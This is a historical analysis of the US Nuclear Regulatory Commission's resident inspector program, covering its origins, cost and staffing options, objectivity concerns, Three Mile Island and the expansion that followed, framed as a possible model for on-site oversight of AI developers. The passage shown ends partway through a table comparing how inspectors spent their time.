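# The NRC Resident Inspector Program and Its Use as a Model for On-Site Oversight of AI Developers

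## What is a resident inspector, and how were reactors inspected before?

A resident inspector is an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who works full time at one nuclear power plant and has an office there. The NRC is the federal agency that licenses and oversees civilian nuclear power. Each plant normally has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC glossary entry *Resident Inspector*. The NRC had about 150 in late 2022, including some at factories that make reactor fuel and at reactors under construction. The NRC (2026) kept the minimum of two when it adopted reductions in routine inspection in March of that year.

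The NRC stations resident inspectors at reactors so that the government can see for itself what goes on there. Under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the current manual for inspecting operating plants, residents are the agency's main on-site presence for "direct observation and verification" of the work. Direct verification means watching a job or taking a measurement oneself instead of reading the operating company's record of it. Regional inspectors, who are often technical specialists, travel to plants from NRC offices elsewhere. They still do part of the inspecting, and until 1978 they did nearly all of it. Some people would now like governments to place inspectors in much the same way at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

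Many people assume that the program grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted about half of a reactor's core. The dates rule that out:

- June 1974: the NRC's predecessor starts a trial, which runs until October 1976.
- 1977: the NRC's commissioners approve resident inspection as a permanent program.
- 1978: the first 20 resident inspectors take up their posts.
- 28 March 1979: the accident.

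The program's dates come from Lochbaum (2014), *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the accident's date comes from the NRC's *Our History*. The accident did speed up the program's growth, which may be how the confusion arose. The NRC counts from the trial on its *Resident Inspector Program* page, and so celebrated a fiftieth anniversary in 2024, but elsewhere it gives 1978 as the launch.

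### Who answers for a plant's safety

The company that holds the NRC license to build or run a plant, called the licensee, is legally responsible for the plant's safety. The NRC writes the rules, decides who gets a license, and inspects to check whether the licensee is meeting its responsibility. Volgenau (1977), then director of the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement, presented the proposal for resident inspectors to the commissioners in *NRC Inspection Alternatives*. Every option he offered kept this division of responsibility between the licensee and the NRC.

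Volgenau's office summed up the thinking behind the policy as "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". Safety came from conservative design, good components, competent people and sound management, all of which the licensee had to supply. The inspector checked that the licensee had supplied them and was keeping them up. The policy saved the NRC a great deal of labor, and one could read it as an excuse for doing less, but Volgenau's staff also worried about independence. They wanted safety problems corrected without inspectors becoming part of the licensee's own system of control, because an inspector who helps run that system can hardly judge it afterwards.

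In its March 2026 *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC reminds licensees that they remain responsible for safety and must correct every violation of the rules. According to the agency's 2026 manual, inspectors look at only small samples of what a licensee does in any area.

Inspectors mostly sample how well a plant applies a design principle called defense in depth, which means several layers of protection against the same accident. Volgenau's office described three layers. First, the plant's basic design should prevent accidents through quality parts, duplicate systems and controls that fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong. Second, safety systems should stop any incident that still occurs, or limit its damage. Third, further systems stand ready for a severe accident in which the protective systems fail at the same time. Bad welds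 or skipped tests can undermine these layers, so each licensee also runs a quality assurance program, a routine of checks and records that gives it grounds for confidence that important parts will work. Before 1978 the NRC mainly inspected that program, reasoning that if the licensee's controls were sound, the hardware would be too.

The NRC was only two years old when its commissioners took up Volgenau's proposal, but it had inherited its method of inspection from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946. An act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties proved incompatible inside a single agency. They quote an AEC commissioner,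 Willard Libby, who feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Not long afterwards the AEC allowed a group of utilities to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own panel of outside safety experts. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the AEC, and the NRC took over its regulatory work on 19 January 1975.

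### Inspection from the regional offices

In 1977 the NRC's reactor inspectors worked from five regional offices, including Philadelphia, Atlanta and Chicago. (There are now four, and under the reorganization described in NRC's *Changes Ahead*, from April 2026, their reactor inspectors come under one new national office.) Volgenau's staff expected 178 reactors, or units, at 98 sites in fiscal year 1978, many of them still unfinished. A site can hold several units. The regions had roughly 153 inspectors to cover reactor construction and operation, not counting radiation protection specialists.

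Inspection began before a plant was built. An applicant for a construction permit had to show the NRC an acceptable quality assurance program. Inspectors then spot-checked the construction work, witnessed some of the tests on the finished systems, and followed the first loading of fuel and the rise to full power. Routine operation came next and could last for decades.

An operating reactor typically received about two visits a month, each lasting two to three days, from one inspector or a small team. Inspectors were of two kinds. Project inspectors were generalists who kept track of everything outstanding at a site and served as the licensee's usual contact. Technical support inspectors were specialists who covered a single field and traveled from plant to plant. Volgenau's staff put the requirement for a site with one operating unit at 820 hours of on-site inspection a year, including 340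 for radiation protection and environmental checks. The project inspector, whose job was to know the plant as a whole, accounted for 210 of the 820 hours, or about 26 working days. Between visits, the project inspector relied on telephone calls to the licensee for news of the plant.

A regional inspector spent about 25 percent of working time at plants, close to 500 hours a year, and most of the rest at the regional office preparing inspections, evaluating the results and writing them up. About 20 to 30 percent of the time on site went to watching work or making independent measurements. This direct verification therefore took up roughly 5 to 7.5 percent of the inspector's working time, or 100 to 150 hours a year, usually spread over more than one plant.

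Inspectors spent most of their remaining hours on site reading documents and talking to staff. An inspector would read the licensee's procedure for a task, such as testing a pump, and judge whether it met the rules and made technical sense. The inspector then reviewed operating records and interviewed staff to confirm that they routinely followed the procedure. For a small part of the program, the inspector also watched the test or checked the result independently.

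There was a case for relying on records. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inspection program soon after the first resident inspectors arrived. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), the GAO's report, noted that records give a complete history of a plant's operation, whereas observation gives confidence in the quality of the work. An inspector who is at a plant five days a month can watch work only on those days. The logs cover the whole month, although the licensee writes them.

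The planned inspection program took up most of a regional inspector's time on site, leaving little time to pursue other concerns. Volgenau's staff said about 20 percent of on-site time was set aside for unprogrammed observation or areas of particular concern, but elsewhere in the same study they put the time available for pursuing technical questions outside the planned program at less than 10 percent. The two figures may measure slightly different things.

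The visits were not much of a surprise either. NRC policy favored unannounced inspections where possible, but regional supervisors could warn the licensee in advance, because an inspector who arrived unannounced might find the necessary records or people missing. Officials in the inspection office told GAO that a warning made little difference, because utility managers could generally predict when a particular inspection was due and inspectors took as long as 30 minutes to get through the gate.

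### Three complaints

By 1977, critics of this system had been making three complaints for some time, and Volgenau passed them on to the commissioners. The critics said that there were too few inspections, that inspectors spent too little time at the plant, and that they spent too much of that time on paperwork instead of watching work and tests.

His own figures largely support the last two. He still held that the existing program gave reasonable assurance of public safety, and his staff, writing two years before Three Mile Island, credited its philosophy with at least part of the industry's excellent safety record. But they were troubled that, with so few inspection hours on site, the NRC had to place considerable confidence in licensees' records of work that no inspector had seen. The staff did not accuse licensees of falsifying anything, but they thought it prudent to check more.

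GAO's auditors were harsher, at least about plants under construction. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Needs To Aggressively Monitor and Independently Evaluate Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (1978) found that inspectors did little independent testing, relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations, and did not routinely talk to construction workers. GAO's *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants* (1981), which summarized those findings, reported that inspectors spent about 50 days a year at construction sites and about four of those days observing tests. When a problem was found, the construction contractor normally decided on the repair, carried it out, and then inspected and accepted its own work. The auditors concluded that, in practice, responsibility for quality fell first to the contractors and only secondarily to the licensees and the NRC, which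 was not the division of duties on which the NRC had built its program.

The auditors also examined 45 items in inspection reports and judged 31 deficient, for reasons ranging from poor reporting to an inspector's acceptance of an inadequate fix by the licensee. Having inspectors spend more time watching work at the plant, rather than reading, would therefore not have been enough to solve the problem.

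In 1974 the regulators themselves traced 63 percent of construction and operating problems to errors by vendors, the firms that supply a plant's components, and determined that the utilities were not inspecting those vendors properly. This may be the strongest evidence against the old approach, which tested the utilities' controls and so worked well only when those controls did. The government responded with a separate program for inspecting vendors, which GAO's auditors thought was helping, though they wanted improvements.

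It is harder to say how much danger this created, because the complaints concern hours and methods. Neither the NRC nor its critics could show how many hazards the regional inspectors had missed, or how many they would have caught with twice the time. In 1979 GAO reported that the agency still had no definitive way to measure whether its inspections were effective. The case against the regional system therefore rested on the reasonable judgment that a regulator who sees so little of the work firsthand is relying too much on trust.

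The system had strengths, and the auditors did not want the NRC to give it up. Specialists who visited many plants could compare one licensee with another, which someone posted to a single site cannot easily do. They also returned to an office of colleagues who did the same job. Volgenau's staff thought that visiting inspectors had little opportunity to grow too close to the people at any one plant.

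More frequent visits by the same inspectors would have answered part of the criticism, but travel limited how often they could go. Inspectors already spent a quarter of their time at plants, and the staff calculated that any further increase would routinely have them traveling every other week.

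## Why did the NRC decide to station inspectors at every site?

Inspectors would spend less time traveling and more time at the plants if they lived nearby, and the AEC proposed this early in 1974. In the two-year trial that followed, two inspectors each moved to a place where they could cover two reactor sites, and worked from there instead of from a regional office.

The NRC's evaluators liked the results. According to Volgenau, the inspectors watched more of the work at the plants, and the NRC knew more about the plants' condition. Licensees accepted the inspectors more readily, gave them easier access to records, spent less effort on supporting inspections and paid more attention to the rules. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, recalled that better use of inspectors' time seemed likely to offset added administration and relocation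 costs.

The trial also produced no detectable loss of objectivity, which is the NRC's term for an inspector's freedom from both partiality and hostility toward a licensee. This is weak evidence because the trial had only two inspectors. If one inspector in ten grew too close to a plant's staff within two years, there would still be an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither of these two did. It is also hard to tell whether a licensee has come to like an inspector because the inspector is good at the job or because the inspector has become undemanding.

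The trial also did not test stationing an inspector at every site, since both inspectors divided their time between sites. The evaluators recommended resident inspectors for places with three or more operating reactors within about 25 miles. They thought resident inspectors would also suit a single plant during testing and startup, and they saw no reason to rule them out for plants under construction. But few American plants were that close together. Even when Volgenau's staff counted any two sites within a 50-mile radius as a cluster, they found only 11 clusters, containing 21 of the 117 sites they expected in 1981. The other 96 would have kept the regional system the critics were complaining about.

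### The five options

Volgenau's staff finished their study in April 1977, and he sent it to the commissioners with a policy paper, SECY-77-138A. The staff compared five ways of inspecting reactors, each as it would look in fiscal year 1981:

- **Regional:** the existing program of visits from regional offices.
- **Site vicinity:** the regional program, plus 13 inspectors living near the 11 clusters.
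- **Full time on site:** 133 resident inspectors, at least one at each of the 117 sites.
- **Round the clock on site:** five inspectors and a supervisor at each of the 71 sites with a reactor running or starting up, and ordinary residents at the rest.
- **Round the clock in the control room:** the same 133 residents, plus five more inspectors for each of 108 control rooms.

Every option except the regional one also included 157 people for special inspection teams. These teams would travel the country to appraise how licensees managed their plants and take their own measurements to check licensees' work.

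| Option | Staff | Annual cost (millions of dollars) | On-site hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 |
| Site vicinity | 1,098 | 51.3 | 219,600 |
| Full time on site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,780 |
| Round the clock on site | 1,410 | 66.9 | 822,980 |
| Round the clock in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,321,360 |

The staff and cost figures cover Volgenau's whole office, which also inspected fuel factories and other licensees. He recommended full-time resident inspectors, who would more than double the hours on site for about 30 percent more money.

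The staff expected a resident to spend 1,560 hours a year on site, compared with 500 for a regional inspector, because residents would hardly travel. The 1,560 hours were a full working year less a quarter for leave, training and other absences. Residents would also take over much of the regional inspectors' work, so the regions would need 95 fewer reactor inspectors, and posting 133 residents would add only 38 inspectors overall. Most of the 222 extra staff in the full-time plan were for the special teams.

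Some of the gain in hours came from how the staff counted them. They included all the time a resident spent at the site, even at a desk, but regional inspectors did most of their desk work at the regional office, where it did not count. The staff argued that an inspector's presence alone gives people at the plant a chance to talk to the NRC and keeps managers mindful of the rules. They conceded that hours on site do not measure effectiveness directly. After the program's first year or so, Greher and colleagues reported that residents spent somewhat over half of their time on inspection, compared with about 25 percent for regional inspectors, an increase closer to double than to triple.

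Volgenau also made the bolder claim that full-time residents would increase direct observation and measurement eightfold, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. Regional inspectors spent 20 to 30 percent of their on-site hours on such work, which comes to 35,000 to 52,500 hours a year in the 1981 projection. Eight times the lower figure is 280,000 hours, about three quarters of all the on-site time in the full-time plan, and eight times the higher figure is 420,000, more than the plan contained.

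### Why not around the clock?

According to the table, replacing the regional program with the full-time plan would cost $12.3 million a year and add 200,780 hours on site, or about $61 for each added hour. Moving from the full-time plan to round-the-clock inspection would cost another $11.5 million and add 447,200 hours, at about $26 each. Volgenau seems to have recommended the full-time plan but turned down round-the-clock inspection, even though its added hours were cheaper.

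But much of that difference comes from the special teams, which spend relatively little time at plants. The $12.3 million covers both them and the residents. The site-vicinity option is a fairer baseline because it includes the same teams and hardly any residents. Moving from that option to full-time residents adds 156,180 hours for $4.1 million, which is also about $26 an hour. The residents' hours and the round-the-clock hours therefore cost nearly the same, and the choice depended on what the extra hours were worth.

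Volgenau called the choice between full-time and round-the-clock inspection the most difficult in the paper. Round-the-clock inspection needed 263 more people than the full-time plan, and his staff doubted that they would have enough to do. Plants did most of their significant work on the day shift. A full-time resident could attend all the key events and occasionally visit other shifts, so the staff thought that doubling the hours again would add little confidence. They also questioned whether the NRC could hire so many inspectors without lowering its standards, or keep good ones on night shifts with little to inspect.

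The staff liked the control-room option even less. An inspector there would need training equal to a senior reactor operator's, yet would have reason to act only if the licensed operators failed to run the plant safely, which was rare. In an emergency, the operators might defer to the inspector on decisions that belonged to the licensee. The staff also suspected they had underestimated the cost. They had assumed eight-hour shifts, but experience suggested that four hours was a more reasonable time to watch a control room. Shorter shifts would require nine inspectors per control room instead of five, or 972 instead of 540 for 108 control rooms.

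The case against night shifts is sound if the inspector is there to see planned work, such as tests and repairs, but weaker if the inspector is there to help the government understand an accident, because accidents can happen at any hour. In November 1979, GAO sided with the NRC against night shifts. A resident at home would be only minutes from the plant, and the NRC expected the resident only to report on an accident, which one person could do, rather than take charge of it. GAO added that the NRC might have to reconsider if it gave inspectors a more active part in controlling accidents.

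### The criteria

Volgenau's staff also judged each option against five qualitative criteria:

- **Competency:** inspectors should know the regulations, the technology and the particular plant.
- **Utility:** they should have the greatest possible opportunity to observe work that matters to safety.
- **Flexibility:** they should be able to pursue a violation or a safety concern until someone resolves it.
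- **Objectivity:** personal relations should not significantly influence their judgments, and they should get problems corrected without becoming part of the licensee's own controls.
- **Motivation of licensees:** inspection should keep licensees attentive to safety while disrupting their work as little as possible.

Residents would come to know one plant very well, but their competency would suffer in other ways. They would not work with other inspectors every day, formal training would be harder to arrange, and they might never see how other plants were run unless the NRC moved them periodically.

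The staff expected much more from residents in usefulness and flexibility. Their workload estimates imply that the planned inspection program would take an average of about 474 of a resident's 1,560 hours, leaving about 70 percent of the time on site for watching work and following up on anything that looked wrong. Regional inspectors had never had that kind of freedom, and at first the residents didn't either. GAO found in 1979 that the NRC was giving them routine inspections that consisted largely of reviewing records, including a weekly look at the utility's organization and administration. One resident feared that inspectors would miss significant problems because the prescribed procedures left no time to explore.

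The motivation criterion comes closest to explaining why the staff wanted an inspector at every site. Based on the trial, they believed that licensees took the rules more seriously when they saw more of an inspector. Under the site-vicinity option, only licensees with another plant nearby would feel this effect, and having a plant nearby has no bearing on how well a licensee runs its own. A resident at every site would reach all licensees. This was a reason not to choose sites by geography, but the NRC could have chosen them by performance instead, posting residents only where the licensee had a poor record. The staff did not estimate the cost of that option. GAO later urged the NRC to assign residents to the sites most in need of attention.

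Volgenau recommended the full-time plan, but his summary for the commissioners acknowledged that, of the options, it carried the "greatest" possibility of a loss of objectivity. A lone resident would work with the licensee's employees every day and might find friends only among them. A resident might also be drawn into the licensee's decisions and then have to inspect the results. The staff thought round-the-clock inspection carried less risk because a group of inspectors would keep one another company and discourage overfamiliarity. They proposed safeguards for the full-time plan, such as regular transfers and visits from the special teams, but admitted that objectivity would be "difficult to maintain".

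The staff did not score the options or say how much weight each criterion carried, so a reader who cared more about objectivity than cost could have used the same study to argue for round-the-clock inspection. GAO's auditors called the criteria "very subjective", though they also had to rely on subjective evidence when they supported the program. Volgenau's staff did propose to re-examine the program within 18 months of its start.

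### The decision

Volgenau's staff thought residents would give the NRC a stronger technical basis for its judgments. They also wanted a program that would convince the public, because one that failed to, they wrote, would "continually be the subject of controversy and suspicion", however good it was technically. Full-time residents answered all three of the critics' complaints in a way that anybody could understand.

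The NRC staff presented public confidence as an additional benefit of changes they thought worthwhile anyway, not as a substitute for better inspection. The licensees seem to have partly shared a more cynical view, that an inspector with an office at the plant reassures the neighbors whether or not the inspector finds anything. Those interviewed for the report by Greher and colleagues were enthusiastic about residents and generally thought the program might increase public acceptance of nuclear power, but they were unwilling to say that it made the plants safer.

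President Carter also encouraged the program. In April 1977, the month of the staff study, he asked the NRC to place resident inspectors at power reactors and other nuclear sites. The staff said their work was consistent with the new administration's interest in federal oversight of the industry. Two years later the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told a congressman that the Commission itself had initiated the program, with the support and encouragement of Congress, and did not mention Carter. The dates mostly support Hendrie's account, since the trial began more than two years before Carter took office, but Carter's request probably made the proposal harder to refuse.

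In June 1977, the commissioners approved a slightly smaller program than Volgenau had recommended. He had asked for inspectors at every site with a construction permit or an operating license. According to the NRC's *Revised inspection program for nuclear power plants* (1978), the commissioners agreed to station them at all operating plants but only at selected plants under construction. They also approved the special teams, more direct measurement by NRC inspectors, and better training and career development.

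In July, Volgenau (1977) told the commissioners in *Resident Inspection Program* that the first eight sites would be Millstone Point, Salem, Browns Ferry, North Anna, D. C. Cook, Midland, Arkansas Nuclear One and San Onofre. His office had looked for a mix that covered all five regions, several types of reactor, plants at different stages from construction to operation, and sites with many apparent problems as well as sites with few. It also wanted sites with a heavy workload so that the first residents would gain experience quickly. The start was provisional because the NRC still had to secure the money and positions through the budget.

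### Two reservations in Congress

In 1978 the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce approved the NRC's request for its inspection office without change, but recorded two reservations about resident inspectors, which Greher and colleagues reproduce. The committee feared that an inspector posted to a plant would become so familiar with the operator or contractor that their objectivity would suffer. It said it was not questioning anyone's character. Residents would see more of the licensee's people than of their own colleagues, and the committee considered some loss of objectivity "a natural outgrowth" of that.

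The committee also doubted that any one person had the range of technical knowledge needed to oversee the construction and operation of an entire nuclear plant. It asked the NRC to report on the program's progress and problems by January 1980.

Round-the-clock inspection would have partly met both objections. The six people at an operating site would have had one another's company, and they could have included specialists such as a health physicist, who deals with radiation protection. The staff had calculated that such a team could carry out the full inspection program at the reactor without help from the regions. The NRC had judged that round-the-clock inspection was not worth another $11.5 million a year.

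The NRC conceded the committee's point that no resident was qualified in every technical area. Greher and colleagues replied that the program did not depend on such breadth. The resident was a generalist who acted as the site's principal inspector, and specialists from the regional offices would continue to make the in-depth technical inspections. Volgenau's staff had planned this division of work from the start, expecting a resident to recognize a problem in an unfamiliar field and refer it to someone who understood it.

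Volgenau's staff projected 151,280 hours of on-site reactor inspection for 1981. They assigned 63,059 of those hours, or 42 percent, to residents and the other 58 percent, including all the health physics, to visiting inspectors from the regions. Each resident would still spend far more time at the plant than anyone else from the NRC.

This was a reasonable answer as long as the regions had enough specialists to send. But new recruits needed about two years of training before they could work at a plant, so the first residents had to come from the existing force of about 153 reactor inspectors. Volgenau's staff planned to move 35 of them to sites in fiscal year 1978 and another 13 the year after, and expected 15 percent of the remaining inspectors to quit or retire each year. They warned that the regions would lose a significant part of their experienced workforce just when residents needed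 its support. By March 1980, Greher and colleagues were reporting that the program had depleted the NRC's pool of experienced inspectors, and that some people at the agency worried about the regions' ability to inspect plants and respond to incidents.

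## What did Three Mile Island change?

According to Greher and colleagues, the NRC had 18 resident inspectors in place at the end of 1978, with 11 at operating plants and none at Three Mile Island.

The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, in the second of the plant's two units. It probably started when equipment that purifies the water returning from the turbine interrupted the flow. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to bring it down, and the valve stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators thought the system had too much water when it had too little, and they cut back the emergency cooling, which let the core overheat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change*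 (1979), concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The twelve commissioners, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, put much of the blame on poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on warnings from earlier incidents at similar plants.

The commission also asked whether the plant had a resident inspector. Victor Stello, who by then ran the NRC's inspection office, replied that it did not in *Response to President's Commission on Three Mile Island* (Stello, 1979). He said one had been due late in fiscal year 1979 or early in fiscal year 1980 (around autumn 1979). He expected every site with an operating reactor to have a resident by the end of February 1981.

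### Would a resident have made a difference?

Both units at Three Mile Island received more hours of NRC inspection than the national average. Stello reported that from January 1978 to 1 May 1979, inspectors spent 1,751 hours on Unit 2 and 963 on the older Unit 1, compared with an average of 818 per unit. Unit 2 was new, and new reactors get extra inspection while the licensee tests them and starts them up. The period also runs a month past the accident, so the Unit 2 figure may overstate how much inspection took place beforehand.

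The inspectors spent few of those hours watching tests. For the NRC's *Lessons Learned From Three Mile Island* (1979), a group of the agency's own inspectors and supervisors reviewed the inspection reports on Unit 2. More than 40 percent of the hours went to reviewing procedures and test results. About 12 percent went to watching tests, or perhaps 20 percent including the time inspectors could use as they saw fit. The group counted 81 inspections between early 1976 and the accident, by 46 different inspectors. The project inspector, who was supposed to keep track of the whole plant, took part in 37 of them, and the NRC changed project inspectors twice during the unit's testing and startup.

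There were plenty of problems for a resident to see. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Nobody systematically checked valve positions when shifts changed. On the day of the accident, two valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators were shut when they should have been open, possibly because workers had left them that way after a test two days earlier. For weeks, the pipe downstream of the relief valve had been hotter than 130°F, the temperature at which the company's procedure required operators to close a backup valve. The NRC reviewers noted that if the operators had followed this procedure, the backup valve would have been closed before the accident began.

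This is probably the best evidence that a resident could have prevented the accident. An inspector who came through the control room every morning might well have asked about a pipe that stayed too hot for weeks, whereas a visitor with a list of procedures to review could easily miss it. But under the NRC's rules, inspectors ordinarily looked only at equipment classed as "safety-related". The relief valve was not in that class because it had a backup valve behind it, and the President's Commission found that the backup valve was excluded because it had the relief valve in front of it. A resident following the program as written would have had no particular reason to look at either valve.

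Inspectors also could not count on the licensee to fix the problems they found. NRC inspectors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in radiation protection and equipment calibration at Three Mile Island. The NRC reviewers concluded that the inspection program there was better at identifying problems than at getting them corrected. They suggested several possible reasons: managers may not have backed the inspectors' findings, the regulations may have been too vague to enforce, the findings may have been poorly supported, or the inspectors may not have pushed hard enough. A resident could have pressed the company every day, which might have helped with the last two, but the first two were problems at headquarters.

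In January 1979 an NRC inspector, J. S. Creswell, wrote a memorandum about an incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. With hindsight, the reviewers thought he might have identified some of the design factors that contributed to the accident. The NRC handled his memorandum promptly by its own procedures, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in time. A resident inspector who knew only Three Mile Island would have been less able than Creswell to make the connection between the two plants.

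GAO's November 1979 review addressed the question most directly. Its auditors expected residents to improve safety but thought them "not necessarily able to prevent another Three Mile Island type of accident". That seems about right, because the accident began at four in the morning, when a resident would not have been at the plant, and its outcome depended on what the operators did in the early stages.

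The stronger argument for a resident is that one could have gone to the control room once the accident was under way and reported to the NRC from there. From 7:04 until 8:00 that morning the plant could not get through to the NRC, because its calls went to the regional office's answering service, which could not reach the duty officer and had no instructions to try anyone else. The NRC's response centers opened at about eight, four hours after the accident began, and for days afterwards NRC managers struggled to get timely information about the reactor. Greher and colleagues describe a resident in the Midwest whom the licensee called at home when a reactor shut down late at night. The resident drove in, judged that there was no serious problem, and told headquarters.

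The NRC also had a cheaper remedy for part of the problem, which weakens even this case. After the accident, it installed direct telephone lines from the control rooms of all power reactors to its regional offices and headquarters. But over these lines the NRC could learn only what people at the plant knew and chose to report, and at Three Mile Island the operators had misunderstood what was happening. The NRC reviewers wanted both telephone lines and resident inspectors. They also recommended giving each resident a pager and a four-wheel-drive vehicle with a radio and a mobile telephone.

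### Two inspectors instead of one

After the accident, outsiders pressed the NRC to inspect all plants much more. In July 1979 Stello's office recommended one full-time inspector for every unit that was running or preparing to start, plus a resident for the whole site. Later that month the commissioners approved an expanded program with at least two residents at most sites. According to Greher and colleagues, sites with one or two units would have two residents and sites with three units would have three. This was slightly less than the office had recommended, which was three inspectors for a two-unit site. Four months later GAO was still describing the larger version as the NRC's plan, with 174 residents by the end of fiscal year 1981.

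The second resident had a narrower job than the senior resident inspector, who was more experienced, led NRC inspection at the site and covered a variety of subjects. The new inspectors were to spend nearly all their time on direct verification. They would follow safety tests from the calibration of the instruments to the return of the equipment to service. They would also check for valves and switches left in the wrong position after maintenance, the same kind of error as the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

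Teknekron Research, a contractor, interviewed 62 employees of six licensees for the 1980 report to Congress. Almost all of them thought their plants had too little "inspectable activity" to keep more than one resident inspector busy, and that a second would find no more problems that mattered. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Volgenau's staff had made much the same argument against round-the-clock inspection only two years earlier. Another reason the NRC sent two inspectors was that a colleague might help a resident stay objective.

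Greher and colleagues report that Congress funded 146 additional positions for the expansion in May 1979, two months before the commissioners approved the new program. The positions cannot all have been for residents in the first year, because the staffing goal for the end of fiscal year 1980 rose by only 81, from 76 to 157. The NRC planned to assign 135 of the 157 to operating sites, 20 to plants under construction and 2 to fuel factories. It planned to put seven at Three Mile Island alone.

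The original schedule called for 98 residents by 1982. The NRC now wanted about 50 percent more, two years sooner. It also included resident inspectors at operating reactors in its May 1980 action plan responding to the accident, but by then it had been placing them for nearly two years.

### The build-up

The program was behind schedule before the accident. The NRC did not obtain funding until July 1978, and it was supposed to have 22 inspectors on site by the end of September. It managed eight, since people could not sell their houses and move their families in two months. Greher and colleagues give these figures for the period that followed:

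| Date | Residents planned | Residents on site |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1978 | 22 | 8 |
| End of December 1978 | – | 18 |
| 30 September 1979 | 49 | 40 |
| 30 November 1979 | – | 57 |
| 30 September 1980 | 157 | – |

The accident partly caused the 1979 shortfall, because the NRC sent people to Three Mile Island who would otherwise have worked on the program. By the end of November, the NRC had 57 resident inspectors at their sites and had chosen another 60 who had not yet moved. It still had to find 40 more in ten months.

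The number of resident inspectors grew faster than the number of sites they covered, because many sites were getting a second resident. In November 1979 residents covered 45 sites, including three fuel factories, while 42 sites still had none. By December 1982 they covered 82 nuclear plant sites, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. The program's annual funding more than quadrupled, from about $2.7 million in fiscal year 1978 to $11.4 million in fiscal year 1982. The 1978 figure doesn't give a sensible cost per inspector, because only eight were in place at the end of that year. The NRC's whole inspection staff, including regional inspectors, grew from about 200 in 1975 to about 475 at the end of 1982.

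The sources disagree about the program's early history. GAO wrote in 1983 that the NRC began in the summer of 1978 by moving 20 inspectors to 20 sites, which is hard to reconcile with the counts of eight inspectors in September and 18 in December unless the moves took until early 1979. GAO also dated the program's expansion to 1981 and said the new minimum was one resident per site, with more depending on the plant's design, the utility's record and the supply of trained inspectors. Greher and colleagues were writing in March 1980, so they are very unlikely to have been wrong about a decision the commissioners made in July 1979. GAO may have been describing a later decision to extend residents to every plant under construction, since the 1979 program had covered only some of them.

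### The price of speed

The NRC drew its senior residents mainly from its experienced regional inspectors, who were also next in line to become supervisors. The regions needed more supervisors to manage a workforce now spread across the country. Greher and colleagues thought the resulting damage would have been less serious if the agency had staffed the program more slowly or been willing to transfer people from its licensing office. They still judged that the benefits of early placement outweighed the damage.

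Many of the regional inspectors did not want to move to the plants. In November 1980 the director of the inspection office told his superior that 17 percent of the inspectors of operating reactors had left in the past year, compared with 3.5 percent the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been notified of a move to a plant or had reason to expect one, and a few were residents. GAO later contacted four former inspectors, who all said they had left rather than relocate. The moves were also expensive for the inspectors who made them.

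The loss of 17 percent was close to the 15 percent a year that Volgenau's staff had assumed in 1977. But they had planned for a smaller program, and replacements took 18 to 24 months to train. The director complained that too many of his positions were vacant or filled by trainees.

The special teams, which were meant partly to check that inspectors stayed objective, also suffered. Volgenau had wanted 157 people for them by 1981. At the end of fiscal year 1979, the NRC's performance appraisal branch had 10 people in 15 authorized positions, and several of the 10 were away investigating the accident. GAO found that in about two years the team had evaluated the management of five reactor sites, none of which had a resident. GAO had looked to these teams to show whether the inspection program was working. The NRC was expanding the resident program while neglecting one of the main safeguards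 it had promised.

The NRC hired from outside to fill the second post at each site. Most of the junior residents came from utilities or the Navy and went straight to a plant, where they got their NRC training on the job. According to GAO, the NRC had originally required every candidate to have at least 18 months' experience at the agency and an above-average record. GAO acknowledged that the NRC was under extreme pressure to move fast, but thought it would be a mistake to send out underqualified and undertrained inspectors, and questioned whether the NRC should try to finish by the end of fiscal year 1981.

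GAO was also dissatisfied with the training of senior residents. An inspector bound for a pressurized water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, spent seven days on a simulator of a Westinghouse reactor. The reactors at Three Mile Island were built by a different company, Babcock & Wilcox. Someone training for a reactor operator's license normally spent two to three months on a simulator. GAO recommended training comparable to an operator's and suggested that residents attend the utilities' own courses, which several utilities seemed willing to allow. Residents could then judge the quality of the training while learning about the plant. Given what the President's Commission had just found about operator training, attending these courses was a good idea, though perhaps not as a substitute for the NRC's own training.

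Haste also affected where the NRC placed residents. Officials in the three regional offices the auditors visited had informally compiled data on each reactor's performance, but the NRC had not placed residents at all of the plants these officials considered poor performers. Some placements depended on where inspectors were willing to live. One official said the regions could meet their quotas only by letting inspectors volunteer for particular plants.

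### How the first residents spent their time

Greher and colleagues compared how residents and regional inspectors divided their working hours. The figures for residents cover October 1978 to June 1979 and exclude overtime and leave.

| Activity | Regional inspectors (%) | Resident inspectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | 21.4 | 48.8 |
| Investigating particular events or problems | 7.4 | 4.6 |
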